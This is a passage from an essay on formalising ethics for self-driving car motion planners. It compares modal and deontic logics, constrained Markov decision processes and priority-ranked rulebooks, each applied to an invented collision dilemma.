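A cost term for redirecting a threat is harder to define than to add, because a threat can only be redirected if it already had a direction. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger et al., 2021) points out that a motion planner, unlike a trolley, has no initial setting, because it actively calculates every trajectory, including the one that continues straight ahead. A designer would therefore have to choose a baseline and defend it. One reasonable choice is the people whom the car would endanger if it braked in its lane.

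A penalty can also be outweighed. A car with k set at 0.3 will brake in the invented collision but swerve in a worse one, where swerving saves more. Threshold deontologists reason this way, so they can object to the size of the penalty but not to soft constraints as such. Absolutists can object to soft constraints themselves, because no finite penalty expresses a prohibition without exceptions. But even an absolutist has to choose a level of risk that is low enough to ignore, or the car will never move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

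Ranking rules by strict priority avoids assigning them numerical weights, but the designer still has to make similar choices. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) ranks rules this way, and the preferred trajectory still depends on how the designer measures risk and how much of it the designer accepts.

The suspicion is also too broad, because constraints matter in ordinary driving, where a car creates most of its danger and valid trajectories nearly always exist. A firm limit on risk that keeps the car behind a cyclist for half a minute overrides comfort and speed every time it applies. The blocked-lane simulations are a warning, because a designer who sets the penalties too low also loses this protection in everyday traffic. A rule about other people's safety should therefore stay a hard constraint until no trajectory can satisfy all the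 constraints, and only then become a penalty.

Even then, at least one rule could remain a hard constraint. Both theories can forbid a trajectory if the car could take another that is better for someone and worse for nobody. This rule excludes D and the trajectory that endangers the passenger for the sake of equality. It can never exclude every option, because it excludes a trajectory only when a better one is available. However, even a slight benefit to one person can exempt a trajectory from the rule. For example, hard braking may give the passenger a slight neck injury. Not braking would then be better for the passenger, and the rule would no longer exclude D. The designer would have to specify how small a benefit to the passenger is too small to count.

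## Stating ethical rules in logic and decision models

Constraints and cost functions evaluate a trajectory over only the next few seconds, by where the car goes and whom it may hit. They omit the reason for choosing it and have no special way to represent duties that arise once the car has broken a rule, such as the duty to return to its lane. Several researchers have therefore used logic, or models of repeated decisions, to state ethical rules precisely enough for a machine to check.

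### Testing the designer's reasons

Hooker and Kim (2018) argue in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* that an action differs from mere behaviour because the agent has reasons for it. Every action therefore has the form "if these conditions hold, do this", which they call an action plan. An action plan resembles a line of code written by the agent, and ethical tests show whether the agent may adopt it. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, and Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, set out three such tests in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity.

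Suppose that agent a takes the conditions C(a) to justify the action A(a). The plan passes the generalisation test if

◇<sub>a</sub> P(∀x (C(x) ⇒<sub>x</sub> A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

Here ◇<sub>a</sub> means "a can rationally believe that", P means "it is physically possible that", ∀x means "for every agent x", and ∧ means "and". The arrow ⇒ links reasons to the action they justify. In words, a must be able to believe that everyone could adopt the same plan while a's reasons still hold and a still acts on them. A designer might program an ambulance to use its siren on every trip, because it then arrives sooner. If every ambulance did this, other drivers would start to ignore sirens and the ambulance would no longer arrive sooner, so the plan fails.

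Hooker and Kim require a plan to state the agent's reasons as generally as the agent holds them. Otherwise an ambulance driver could claim to use the siren only when late for a meeting with the boss, which happens so rarely that everyone could do it without consequences. If the driver would also use it when late to collect the children from day care, the real reason is being late for something important, and a plan based on that reason fails. This requirement partly answers the objection that one act can fit many maxims. For example, braking in lane can be accurately described as "hitting a person whom the car could have missed", but nobody brakes for that reason.

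The autonomy test forbids a plan that conflicts with another agent's ethical plan, unless that agent has given informed consent. Two plans, C<sub>1</sub> ⇒<sub>a</sub> A<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub> ⇒<sub>b</sub> A<sub>2</sub>, are consistent if

◇<sub>a</sub> P(A<sub>1</sub> ∧ A<sub>2</sub>) ∨ ¬□<sub>a</sub> P(C<sub>1</sub> ∧ C<sub>2</sub>)

where ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and □<sub>a</sub> means "rationality requires a to believe that". So a must be able to believe either that both actions could happen, or that the reasons for them cannot hold together. For example, someone plans to cross the road to a bus stop if no cars are coming. A passer-by who sees a car coming pulls them back. The actions conflict, but one plan applies only when no car is coming and the other only when one is, so the passer-by respects the pedestrian's autonomy. Killing or seriously injuring someone violates it,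 because the victim has many plans that depend on staying alive and well.

The utilitarian test compares a plan with its alternatives:

◇<sub>a</sub> (u(A) ≥ u(B) for every B in E)

The function u gives the expected utility of an action, added up over everyone affected. E is the set of alternatives that are available under the same conditions and pass the other two tests. The designer must therefore be able to believe that no alternative in E would produce more utility.

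What drivers expect of each other can affect which action produces more utility. In some places drivers move into a stream of traffic without waiting for a gap, and others make room for them. Where nobody expects this, it causes accidents, and waiting produces more utility. A survey can establish what drivers expect in a given place. Kim and colleagues argue that such data, like the Moral Machine's, could help to apply an ethical principle but not to choose one, because what people do or prefer does not settle what they ought to do.

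### The driver with a car behind

Kim and colleagues apply the autonomy test to a driver who sees a pedestrian dash into the road while another car follows closely. If the driver brakes hard, the car behind may hit the driver's car, but otherwise the pedestrian will certainly be killed or seriously injured.

Braking passes the autonomy test because the driver can rationally believe that the person behind might escape injury, even if this is improbable. Not braking fails because the driver cannot believe that it is compatible with all the pedestrian's plans, and has no reason to think that the grounds for those plans cannot hold at the same time. Since only braking passes, there is no other plan to compare it with under the utilitarian test, and the driver should brake.

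The verdict depends on whether an injury is certain or only possible, which is a problem in the invented collision. The autonomy test excludes only D, because D is the only option certain to hit someone. Braking in lane and the two swerves all leave some chance that nobody is hurt. If these three also pass the generalisation test, as seems likely, the utilitarian test selects the one with the lowest total risk, which is driving onto the pavement. Tests derived largely from Kantian ethics therefore lead to the same decision as minimising risk alone.

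A designer could tighten the autonomy test by counting a high probability of injury as a violation. But braking in lane has a 90 per cent chance of hitting the pedestrian, so any threshold that ruled out either swerve would also rule out braking. The deontologist's test lacks a term for whether the car created the danger to the person it hits.

Kim and colleagues describe their framework as ecumenical and cite Parfit. They derive the utilitarian test from the Kantian premise that anyone who treats happiness as valuable in itself must treat it as valuable for everyone. But the utilitarian test decides only among plans that pass the other tests, much as a cost function ranks only the trajectories that satisfy hard constraints.

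Many consequentialists could not accept that position. Suppose the car behind carries three people, braking has a 90 per cent chance of killing all of them, and not braking is certain to kill the pedestrian. Braking would then kill 2.7 people on average, and not braking would kill one. The autonomy test still requires the driver to brake, because all three might survive. A consequentialist who judges each act separately must reject this. A rule consequentialist could accept the order of the tests if it did less harm across a fleet of cars, but would probably want an autonomy test that accounted for probability.

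Kim and colleagues borrow the notation of modal logic without defining a proof system, so a computer cannot derive from the formulas alone that a plan is ethical. It can generate a "test proposition" for each plan, but people or machine-learning software must then find out whether the proposition is true. Their method also requires the part of the car's software that makes ethical decisions to consist of if–then rules, which does not suit a planner that scores hundreds of sampled trajectories.

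### A moral constraint on a whole policy

These tests evaluate one plan at a time, but an early decision on a journey can determine which later decisions are possible. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) instead apply a moral rule to what the car would do in every situation it might meet.

They model the journey as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

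- a set of states, such as being on a certain road at a certain speed;
- a set of actions;
- the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- the reward R(s, a, s′) for that step;
- the probability of starting in each state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy, π, assigns an action to every state. Its value, V<sup>π</sup>, is the expected sum of all future rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>, where γ is below 1, so distant rewards count for less.

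An ordinary planner looks for the policy π with the highest value, V<sup>π</sup>. Svegliato and colleagues add the constraint ρ(π), where ρ is a moral principle that every policy either satisfies or violates. They keep ethics out of the reward because a small change to the reward can change a car's behaviour unpredictably, and because including ethics would put travel time and moral duties on a single scale.

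They encode simplified versions of three ethical theories:

| Theory | What the designer supplies | A policy is moral if |
|---|---|---|
| Divine command theory | Forbidden states | No action has any chance of leading to a forbidden state |
| Prima facie duties | Duties, penalties for neglecting them, and a tolerance τ | The expected total penalty is at most τ |
| Virtue ethics | Examples of how a moral driver behaves | Every action matches one that the moral driver took in the same state |

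Prima facie duties come from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that people have several basic duties and that one can outweigh another. All three principles are linear constraints, so standard linear programming methods can find the best moral policy. Svegliato and colleagues leave utilitarianism and Kantianism to future work, but the absolute ban on forbidden states is structured like an absolutist's prohibition, and the limit on expected penalties resembles a satisficing consequentialism.

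### What the moral constraint costs

In the simulations, a car drives across a city on roads with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 miles per hour. It can travel at the limit or 10 miles per hour above or below it, and each road has a 20 per cent chance of heavy pedestrian traffic. The "price of morality" is the value the car loses compared with the best policy without moral constraints. The reward depends on journey time, so the price essentially measures delay.

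| Moral constraint | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: exceeding the limit | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Forbidden: also driving at the limit among many pedestrians | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Virtue: cautious examples | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
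| Virtue: also avoiding highways and busy places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

The stricter version of divine command theory and the cautious version of virtue ethics add exactly the same amount of time to every journey. Both allow the car to drive no faster than the speed limit when there are few pedestrians, and require it to drive below the limit when there are many. This agreement is little evidence about the theories themselves, because the designers chose the forbidden states and the examples of virtue, and neither theory addresses driving 10 miles per hour below the limit.

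The car in these simulations had a duty to drive carefully and a duty to drive smoothly. It neglected careful driving by speeding or by driving at the speed limit among many pedestrians, and smooth driving by going slowly on a quiet road. With a tolerance of 9, it sometimes exceeded the speed limit on the first road when there were few pedestrians, because this saved time and kept the expected penalty within the tolerance.

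Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program a rule into the car. The car could speed among few pedestrians or drive at the limit among many at most once per journey on average, and it could never speed among many pedestrians. Each expert programmed the rule twice, once by changing the rewards and once by defining duties. Defining duties took an average of 24 minutes, and changing the rewards took 45. Every policy based on duties followed the rule, while most of those based on rewards either broke it or made the car drive more slowly than necessary.

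The study included only seven people, and its policies also show a weakness in the method. Each duty-based policy committed exactly one violation, the most it was allowed. A planner that maximises speed will neglect a duty whenever this saves time and the tolerance allows it, whereas Ross thought that a duty could give way to a weightier duty but not to the aim of saving time.

Suppose the forbidden states in the invented collision are those in which the car has hit someone. Every manoeuvre has some chance of leading to one, so no policy satisfies the principle. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealisable and advise its developer to reconsider the model or the moral requirements. This is sensible advice at the design stage, but it can't help a car that is already moving. Suppose instead that the expected penalty is the total risk and the tolerance is 0.3. Both swerves are then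 within the tolerance, but braking in lane is not, and the planner takes the faster route, whether that means swerving towards the oncoming car or the bystander.

When stakeholders disagree, Svegliato and colleagues suggest requiring a policy to satisfy several ethical frameworks at once. The car may then do only what every framework permits, and in the invented collision no action qualifies.

### Obligations that conflict

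Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. In its standard form, something is obligatory if it is true in every acceptable situation, and permitted if it is true in at least one. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) applies this to cars at a pedestrian crossing, where something is obligatory if it is true after every permitted move. Its software learns which moves are permitted from examples of drivers obeying the rules. About 81 of the 384 possible situations never occurred in those examples, so the researchers added one written rule to cover them.

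Standard deontic logic also includes axiom D, which in this example means that a car always has at least one permitted move. If a car had none, any statement would count as true after every permitted move, because there would be no permitted move after which it was false. Braking and not braking would then both be obligatory, which the axiom rules out.

Axiom D makes it impossible to represent two conflicting obligations. Suppose the car in the invented collision must not endanger the pedestrian and must not redirect harm. A permitted move would have to satisfy both rules, and none of the four manoeuvres does, so no move is permitted, which contradicts the axiom. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including an obligation to carry on without braking. Dropping the axiom does not help, because anything still follows from the contradictory obligations, so everything becomes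 obligatory. People in a dilemma believe that they have two duties and can perform only one, not that they must do everything.

One way out is to cancel an obligation. Yu and Lu (2024), in *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, built a system to help designers of self-driving cars explain their decisions. It treats an obligation to do something and an obligation not to do it as a contradiction. If two obligations conflict and the designer prefers one action, however, the system removes the obligation to perform the other:

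O(α) ∧ O(β) ∧ Pref(α, β) → O(α) ∧ ¬O(β)

Here O(α) means that α is obligatory, Pref(α, β) means that the designer prefers α to β, and → means "if … then". The rule gives the car a consistent instruction, but it also removes any record that the car failed in a duty. Many deontologists would say that a car that hits the pedestrian to spare the bystander still owes the pedestrian something, even if it made the right choice.

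### Duties after breaking a rule

What an agent ought to do after failing in a duty is known as a contrary-to-duty obligation. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic handles such obligations badly. A driving version of the puzzle has four statements:

1. The car ought to stay behind the slower car in front.
2. It ought to be that, if the car stays behind, it does not signal to pull out.
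3. If the car does not stay behind, it ought to signal.
4. The car does not stay behind.

All four statements can be true together. But the first two imply that the car ought not to signal, and the last two imply that it ought to. Standard deontic logic treats this as a contradiction, even though it is clear in practice what the car should do.

*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) describes a related problem with the temporal logics that engineers often use to verify self-driving cars. These logics express necessity, and whatever is necessary is true. If an engineer writes "the car ought to stay in its lane" as a necessity, a car that leaves its lane contradicts the rule, and the logic yields no useful conclusion about what the car should do next.

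Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use dominance act utilitarianism, a logic developed by John Horty. It represents the future as a branching tree, in which each complete branch is a history with a value. An action rules out some histories, and it guarantees a result if that result holds in every history that remains. One action dominates another if its histories are better whatever other road users do. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it, and an agent ought to bring about any result that all of its optimal actions guarantee.

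In one example, a car is behind a slower one on a two-lane road. Overtaking risks a head-on collision, so every history in which the car stays behind is better than every history in which it pulls out, and the car ought to stay. If it pulls out anyway, it has new options at the next moment. Every history in which it returns to its lane is now better than every history in which it remains in oncoming traffic, so it ought to return. This contrary-to-duty obligation follows from the values of the histories, so nobody has to write it as a separate rule.

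The same definition produces some odd duties, because whatever is true in all the best histories counts as obligatory, even if it has nothing to do with why they are best. For example, if staying behind always keeps the motor's energy use within a certain range, the car is obliged to keep it within that range.

### The collision under Horty's logic

If the value of a history falls as the total harm in it rises, the four manoeuvres compare as follows.

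| Manoeuvre | Least possible harm | Greatest possible harm | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Brake in lane | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| B. Swerve into the oncoming car | 0 | 0.4 | No |
| C. Swerve onto the pavement | 0 | 0.6 | No |
| D. Do not brake | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes, by A, B and C |

For example, braking in lane has a better outcome than either swerve if the pedestrian jumps clear and the swerving car hits someone, but a worse one if the pedestrian does not jump and the swerve hits nobody. The logic therefore forbids D and permits the other three. In the comparison of the two theories' verdicts, the prohibition on D was the only one that held in every version.

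Despite its name, the logic can use non-utilitarian values. A designer could rank every history in which the car redirects harm below every history in which it brakes, and the car would then be obligated to brake in its lane. The logic determines which obligations follow from a ranking, but the designer has to choose the ranking. When the options are finite, at least one action is always optimal, so the logic cannot represent a dilemma in which the car is obligated to do two incompatible things.

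A car with three permitted manoeuvres still has to pick one. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) notes that deontic logics classify actions only as permitted, forbidden or obligatory. It converts each norm into a degree of compliance that a control system can use continuously. This lets the car compare the permitted options, but it brings back the numerical weights that designers hoped to avoid by using logic.

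Another option is to consider how likely each outcome is, not just whether it could happen. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a version of Horty's logic in which an action is optimal only if it has the highest expected value. In the invented collision, only C then qualifies, so the car has an obligation to drive onto the pavement. Adding probabilities thus replaces a prohibition that both theories support with an obligation that deontologists reject.

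Makarova and Abbas also combine deontic logic with a Markov decision process. Their algorithm maximises the reward for completing a task, subject to an obligation such as having at least a given probability of reaching a goal while avoiding a hazard. It finds a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve, although a very different policy might be better. They say they do not yet deal with conflicts between norms.

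### Turning an industry proposal into obligations

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used Horty's logic to examine Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, rules from Intel's Mobileye division that are meant to prevent all collisions if every car follows them. Under these rules, a car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way unless others give it.

Even the rule against hitting someone from behind has two plausible translations into logic, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) compare in *Algorithmic Ethics*. Under the first, the car ought to guarantee that no such collision happens. If a collision becomes inevitable, this obligation no longer holds. Under the second, the car ought to refrain from deliberately guaranteeing a collision when it could do otherwise. This obligation still holds when a collision is inevitable, but any action satisfies it. Neither translation distinguishes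 a crash at full speed from one after hard braking, so a duty to brake would have to come from the values the designer assigns to the two histories.

Writing the rules in logic also exposed mistakes that are easy to miss in English. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first expressed the right-of-way rule as "either do not proceed, or make sure that everyone has given way". But a car sliding on a wet road cannot avoid proceeding, so the rule required it to make everyone else give way, which is beyond its control. They replaced this with a rule that a car must not proceed unless others have given it the right of way.

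They also changed how they wrote the rule that a car need not wait forever for a perfect gap before changing lanes. In 2020 they wrote it as an obligation not to wait, and in 2021 as a permission to drive assertively. The difference matters to anyone in the next lane, but the proposal's English wording had left it unclear which was meant.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's most serious criticism concerns accidents between other road users. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car is responsible only for avoiding its own collisions. Yet a car that brakes repeatedly can cause the driver behind to do the same, and a third car may then hit the second. They interpret the proposal as allowing the first car to refrain from refraining from such an accident. In Horty's logic, this is equivalent to bringing the accident about, so they conclude that the proposal lets cars facilitate accidents.

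The gap is real, but the proof does not fully cover the example of repeated braking. In this logic, bringing about an accident means guaranteeing it, but repeated braking usually only makes an accident more likely. Mobileye could also reply that having no duty to prevent something is different from deliberately choosing not to prevent it.

The rule closest to a prohibition on redirecting harm requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left it out because it was too vague to formalise. It would forbid a swerve that was certain to hit a bystander, but it does not specify what to do when the swerve has a 30 per cent chance of hitting one.

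### Whether formal ethics misdescribes the machine

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, think it is a mistake even to try to translate moral theories into algorithms. A computer manipulates symbols and numbers without understanding what they refer to, such as dignity, and no set of numerical parameters can capture the history, education and social context that people draw on when they deliberate. In their view, a car that runs a Kantian or utilitarian algorithm is therefore not making an ethical decision. They worry that talk of moral machines leads people to treat cars as responsible for their actions, and perhaps even as legal persons.

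They illustrate their alternative with a coffee machine that decides whom to serve. If it serves young men but never old women, people will rightly call this discrimination, even though the machine has no concept of age or gender. Its designers need to restrict what it does but don't need to give it a conscience.

Hooker and Kim can accept nearly all of this. They regard machines as autonomous only in that they run on internal rules without constant human control, and they treat the programmer as the moral agent. Their tests determine whether a person may install a rule, so it does not matter that the car cannot understand it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call the car an agent with obligations, but an engineer can read these as a specification of how the car must behave.

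Evans and colleagues also borrow from moral theory in their own method, the Ethical Valence Theory, which gives every road user a claim to safety and weights each claim by what the public finds acceptable. They write that its restrictions are inspired by "Kantian or Millian ethics". One of their procedures for unavoidable collisions, based on Rawls, keeps the car within traffic law, protects people who had no part in creating the danger, and then minimises the greatest expected harm to any one person. In the invented collision, the double line rules out B and the ban on using the pavement rules out C. Braking in lane has the lower expected harm of the remaining manoeuvres, so the car brakes, as the deontologist wanted.

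The dispute is therefore mostly about how to describe these systems, but the point about understanding also matters in practice. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes a program that checks possible actions against ranked ethical properties and reports when it cannot decide between them or when every action breaks a strict rule. Each action arrives already labelled, for example as "endangers human life". A proof that the program follows its rules is useful only to the extent that those labels are correct. For a car, a label such as "redirects harm" would depend on whether the sensors had detected the bystander and on where the designer thought the danger was heading before the car turned.

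## Ranking rules so that one can give way

A moving car has to do something even when every possible action breaks a strict rule. Engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, dealt with this by ranking the rules so that a less important rule gives way to a more important one. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) calls a set of rules with these priorities a rulebook.

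The rules can come from traffic law, ethics, local driving habits or passenger comfort. The company's software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rules against scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups.

### Rules as measurements

In a rulebook, a rule is a function r that gives every possible outcome x a number, r(x). The number is zero if the outcome complies fully, and it grows as the breach gets worse. An outcome includes the movements of everyone on the road as well as the car's own trajectory.

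A yes-or-no rule is a poor guide once a car has to break it. If a rule for a 45 km/h speed limit scores a trajectory 0 when it never exceeds the limit and 1 otherwise, it doesn't favor slowing down again after a moment of necessary speeding, because one second of speeding and an hour of it both score 1. Censi and colleagues instead measure how long the car speeds, or multiply that time by the largest excess over the limit. On the combined measure, two seconds with a top speed of 50 km/h score 10, and ten seconds with a top speed of 65 km/h score 200.

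For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A car that can't avoid a collision then still keeps the impact speed as low as possible. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so halving the impact speed removes about three quarters of it. Unlike Gerdes and Thornton's rules, this measure rewards braking that comes too late to prevent a collision. However, it doesn't distinguish one person hit hard from several hit lightly.

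Rulebooks compare all the trajectories that the car can physically follow and exclude none as infeasible. Censi and colleagues reason that the car must pick "the least catastrophic option" even when every outcome is terrible, and a graded measure lets it identify that option.

### Comparing two trajectories

A designer can rank one rule above, below or equal to another, or leave the priority between them undefined. The priorities only have to form a preorder. This means that every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and that if rule 1 ranks at least as high as rule 2, and rule 2 at least as high as rule 3, then rule 1 ranks at least as high as rule 3.

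Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y, written x ≲ y, if x makes up for every rule it breaks more badly than y by doing better on a more important rule. In symbols:

x ≲ y if, for every r with r(x) > r(y), there is an r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y)

Here r′ > r means that r′ has higher priority than r. If every rule ranks strictly above or below every other, this comparison is the lexicographic order, where the most important rule comes first and lower rules only break ties.

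Censi and colleagues illustrate the definition with a car that approaches an obstacle and has four possible trajectories. A score of 1 means the trajectory breaks the rule.

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | Third shortest |
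| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The designer ranks blockage highest and path length lowest, and does not rank lane keeping and clearance against each other. Trajectory b is then better than a because getting past the obstacle matters more than the extra length. Trajectories c and d are also better than a, and c is better than d because it is shorter and otherwise the same.

Trajectories b and c are incomparable. One passes too close to the obstacle and the other leaves the lane. Both get past the obstacle, so neither does better on a more important rule.

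Ranking either lane keeping or clearance above the other gives a complete order. From best to worst, it is b, c, d, a if lane keeping ranks higher and c, d, b, a if clearance does. Censi and colleagues planned paths around a stationary vehicle under both rankings for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe. The car stayed in its lane but passed too close to the vehicle when lane keeping ranked higher, and crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room when clearance did.

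### Changing a rulebook without reversing it

Censi and colleagues allow three ways of making a rulebook more specific:

- Priority refinement adds a priority between two rules.
- Aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding their scores with positive weights.
- Augmentation adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

They prove that if one trajectory was strictly better than another before any of these operations, it is still strictly better afterwards. In the obstacle example, b is better than a however the designer ranks lane keeping and clearance. An international body could therefore publish a base rulebook, and each country could add local rules and priorities without reversing any of its strict preferences. The guarantee does not cover inserting a new rule above existing ones, which can reverse comparisons that depended on the lower rules.

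Aggregating rules brings back numerical weights, but only among rules of equal rank. In one test, the Renault had to change lanes before a junction with a stationary vehicle in the way. Censi and colleagues merged a rule against changing lanes close to a junction with a rule against turning sharply. The planned path then depended on the weight they gave to the rule against sharp turns.

### Who is at fault in an unavoidable collision

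In another test, the researchers gave the planner simulated data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second, and the researchers limited its braking to 3.5 metres per second squared. It needed about 12.9 metres to stop, so it would have had to hit one of the vehicles even if they had been standing still.

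With a single collision rule, which measured the car's expected speed at impact, the planner made the car swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving gave the car more distance to brake. Censi and colleagues then split the rule in two and ranked avoiding collisions that were the car's fault above avoiding collisions that somebody else caused. With this ranking, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side of the road.

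Under the new ranking, the car hit a different vehicle, accepting a faster impact to avoid being at fault. The lower rule would still make the car avoid a collision caused by someone else whenever it could do so without causing one itself. In the invented collision, the same ranking would probably make the car brake in its lane, since the pedestrian stepped into the road and either swerve would put the car at fault.

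### Leaving a moral disagreement open

Censi and colleagues leave priorities undefined where the details don't need to be settled, so that manufacturers can choose. The structure of rulebooks also suits representing disagreements between moral theories, though Censi and colleagues don't use it that way. A designer can fix the priorities that both theories accept and leave the others undefined until someone with the authority to set them does.

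Suppose a rulebook for the invented collision has two main rules. One measures total risk, and the other measures redirected risk, meaning the risk to people who would have been safe if the car had braked in its lane.

| Manoeuvre | Total risk | Redirected risk |
|---|---|---|
| A. Brake in lane | 0.45 | 0 |
| B. Swerve into the oncoming car | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C. Swerve onto the pavement | 0.18 | 0.18 |
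| D. Do not brake | 0.90 | 0 |

Consequentialists and deontologists could both rank these two rules above passenger comfort but disagree about which rule comes first. If that priority is left undefined, A is better than D, C is better than B, and A and C are incomparable. That leaves braking or driving onto the pavement, the same two manoeuvres that remained after removing everything both theories forbid. Because both rules rank above comfort, D stays excluded even when hard braking slightly strains the passenger's neck, as long as the designer counts the strain as discomfort.

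The designer can settle the choice between A and C in three ways. If redirected risk ranks first, the car brakes. If total risk ranks first, it drives onto the pavement. If the rules rank equally, the designer can combine them as total risk plus w times redirected risk, and the car brakes if w is more than 1.5. By the theorem, none of these decisions can rank B above C or D above A. People who disagree about how to rank the two rules can therefore let someone decide without changing the rankings they agree on.

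But the case against B depends on how the rule measures redirected risk. If the rule counts only the highest risk to any one newly endangered person, B scores 0.10 and C still scores 0.18. B is then better than C on one rule and worse on the other. A is better than D on either measure, so the choice is between A, B and C.

If the regulator leaves a priority undefined, the manufacturer's software will determine it, because the planner has to follow one trajectory. Censi and colleagues think that priorities about safety and liability should come from national or global regulation after an informed public discussion, not from engineers. One order may not suit every road. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, presents its priority orders only as reference baselines because different driving contexts need different ones.

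### Any amount of lower-ranked harm

Under strict priority, the smallest difference in the higher-ranked risk overrides any difference in the lower-ranked one. This problem is hard to see in the invented collision because its numbers are small. If avoiding redirected risk ranks first, the car must brake even when braking would certainly kill ten people and swerving would kill nobody, apart from a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a bystander. Many deontologists would reject that result. The opposite ranking has a similar problem, because a reduction of 0.0001 in total risk would justify shifting any amount of danger onto people who had been safe.

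A designer can give the two rules equal rank, which allows trade-offs but requires a weight, or keep the ranking and change what the top rule measures. A threshold deontologist could count redirected risk only when the swerve fails to halve the total risk. Both swerves in the invented collision halve it, so all four manoeuvres would tie on the top rule, and total risk would then select C. An absolutist would want neither change and may consider the result with ten deaths correct if the risk to the bystander is large enough to count.

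### A top rule that is always slightly at risk

Uncertainty causes a related problem in ordinary driving. Almost every trajectory near a pavement has some chance of hitting someone, and two trajectories seldom have exactly the same chance. If avoiding pedestrians is the top rule and has no tolerance for small differences in risk, the car will always take the trajectory with the lowest chance, even when the difference is one in a billion. The lower rules will hardly ever affect the decision, and the car might not drive past a bus stop.

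*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* gives each rule a risk measure and a threshold to deal with this. The measure, ρ, turns the range of possible breaches into one number. It could be the average breach, the worst possible breach, or the average over the worst few per cent of cases. The rule then counts only the excess over the threshold γ:

r<sub>risk</sub> = max(ρ − γ, 0)

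All trajectories below the threshold tie on that rule, so the choice between them depends on lower-ranked rules. The original rulebooks compared outcomes after everyone had moved, whereas this version compares trajectories before the car knows what other people will do. It also accounts for people reacting to the car.

An incident in Romania motivated the worked example. A Tesla swerved into an oncoming car while avoiding a person who had fallen onto the road. In the example, a car travels at 15 metres per second towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. If the car keeps its speed, the chance that someone steps out is 0.001. If it slows gently, pedestrians may think it is giving way, and the chance rises to 0.01.

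Under the collision rule, a crash is scored by the square of the impact speed, which is 225 at full speed and 175 after gentle slowing. Slowing has a worse expected score, 1.75 compared with 0.225, but a better worst case. Braking hard to a stop or moving one metre sideways avoids a collision, but hard braking is uncomfortable and holds up traffic, and moving sideways breaks the lane-keeping rule. Lane keeping ranks below collisions and above comfort and traffic flow.

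| What the designer accepts | Best trajectory |
|---|---|
| A collision probability of 0.001 | Keep going |
| Only a lower probability, and no departure from the lane | Brake to a stop |
| Only a lower probability, but a one-metre departure from the lane | Move sideways |
| A worst possible impact of 14 metres per second, and no departure from the lane | Slow gently |

The ranking of the rules is the same in every row. If a regulator set the rulebook and let designers add the risk measures, the designers would therefore make the decision that determines how the car drives. A fleet with a threshold that accepted a 0.001 probability of hitting someone at every group of pedestrians would hit someone about once in every thousand encounters.

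A threshold also makes the car treat nearly equal risks very differently. If the limit on collision risk is 0.001, reducing a risk of 0.00101 takes priority over every lower rule, while a risk of 0.00099 is ignored. The designer can soften this effect by adding a lower-ranked rule that weighs the remaining collision risk against comfort.

In a dilemma, changing the threshold can reverse the moral ranking of the car's options. Suppose the rule against redirecting risk ranks first in the invented collision. With a threshold of zero, the car brakes in its lane. With a threshold of 0.18 or more, driving onto the pavement no longer counts as redirecting risk, so the car swerves. The designer therefore needs to defend the threshold as carefully as the ranking of the rules.

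### Finding the best trajectory in time

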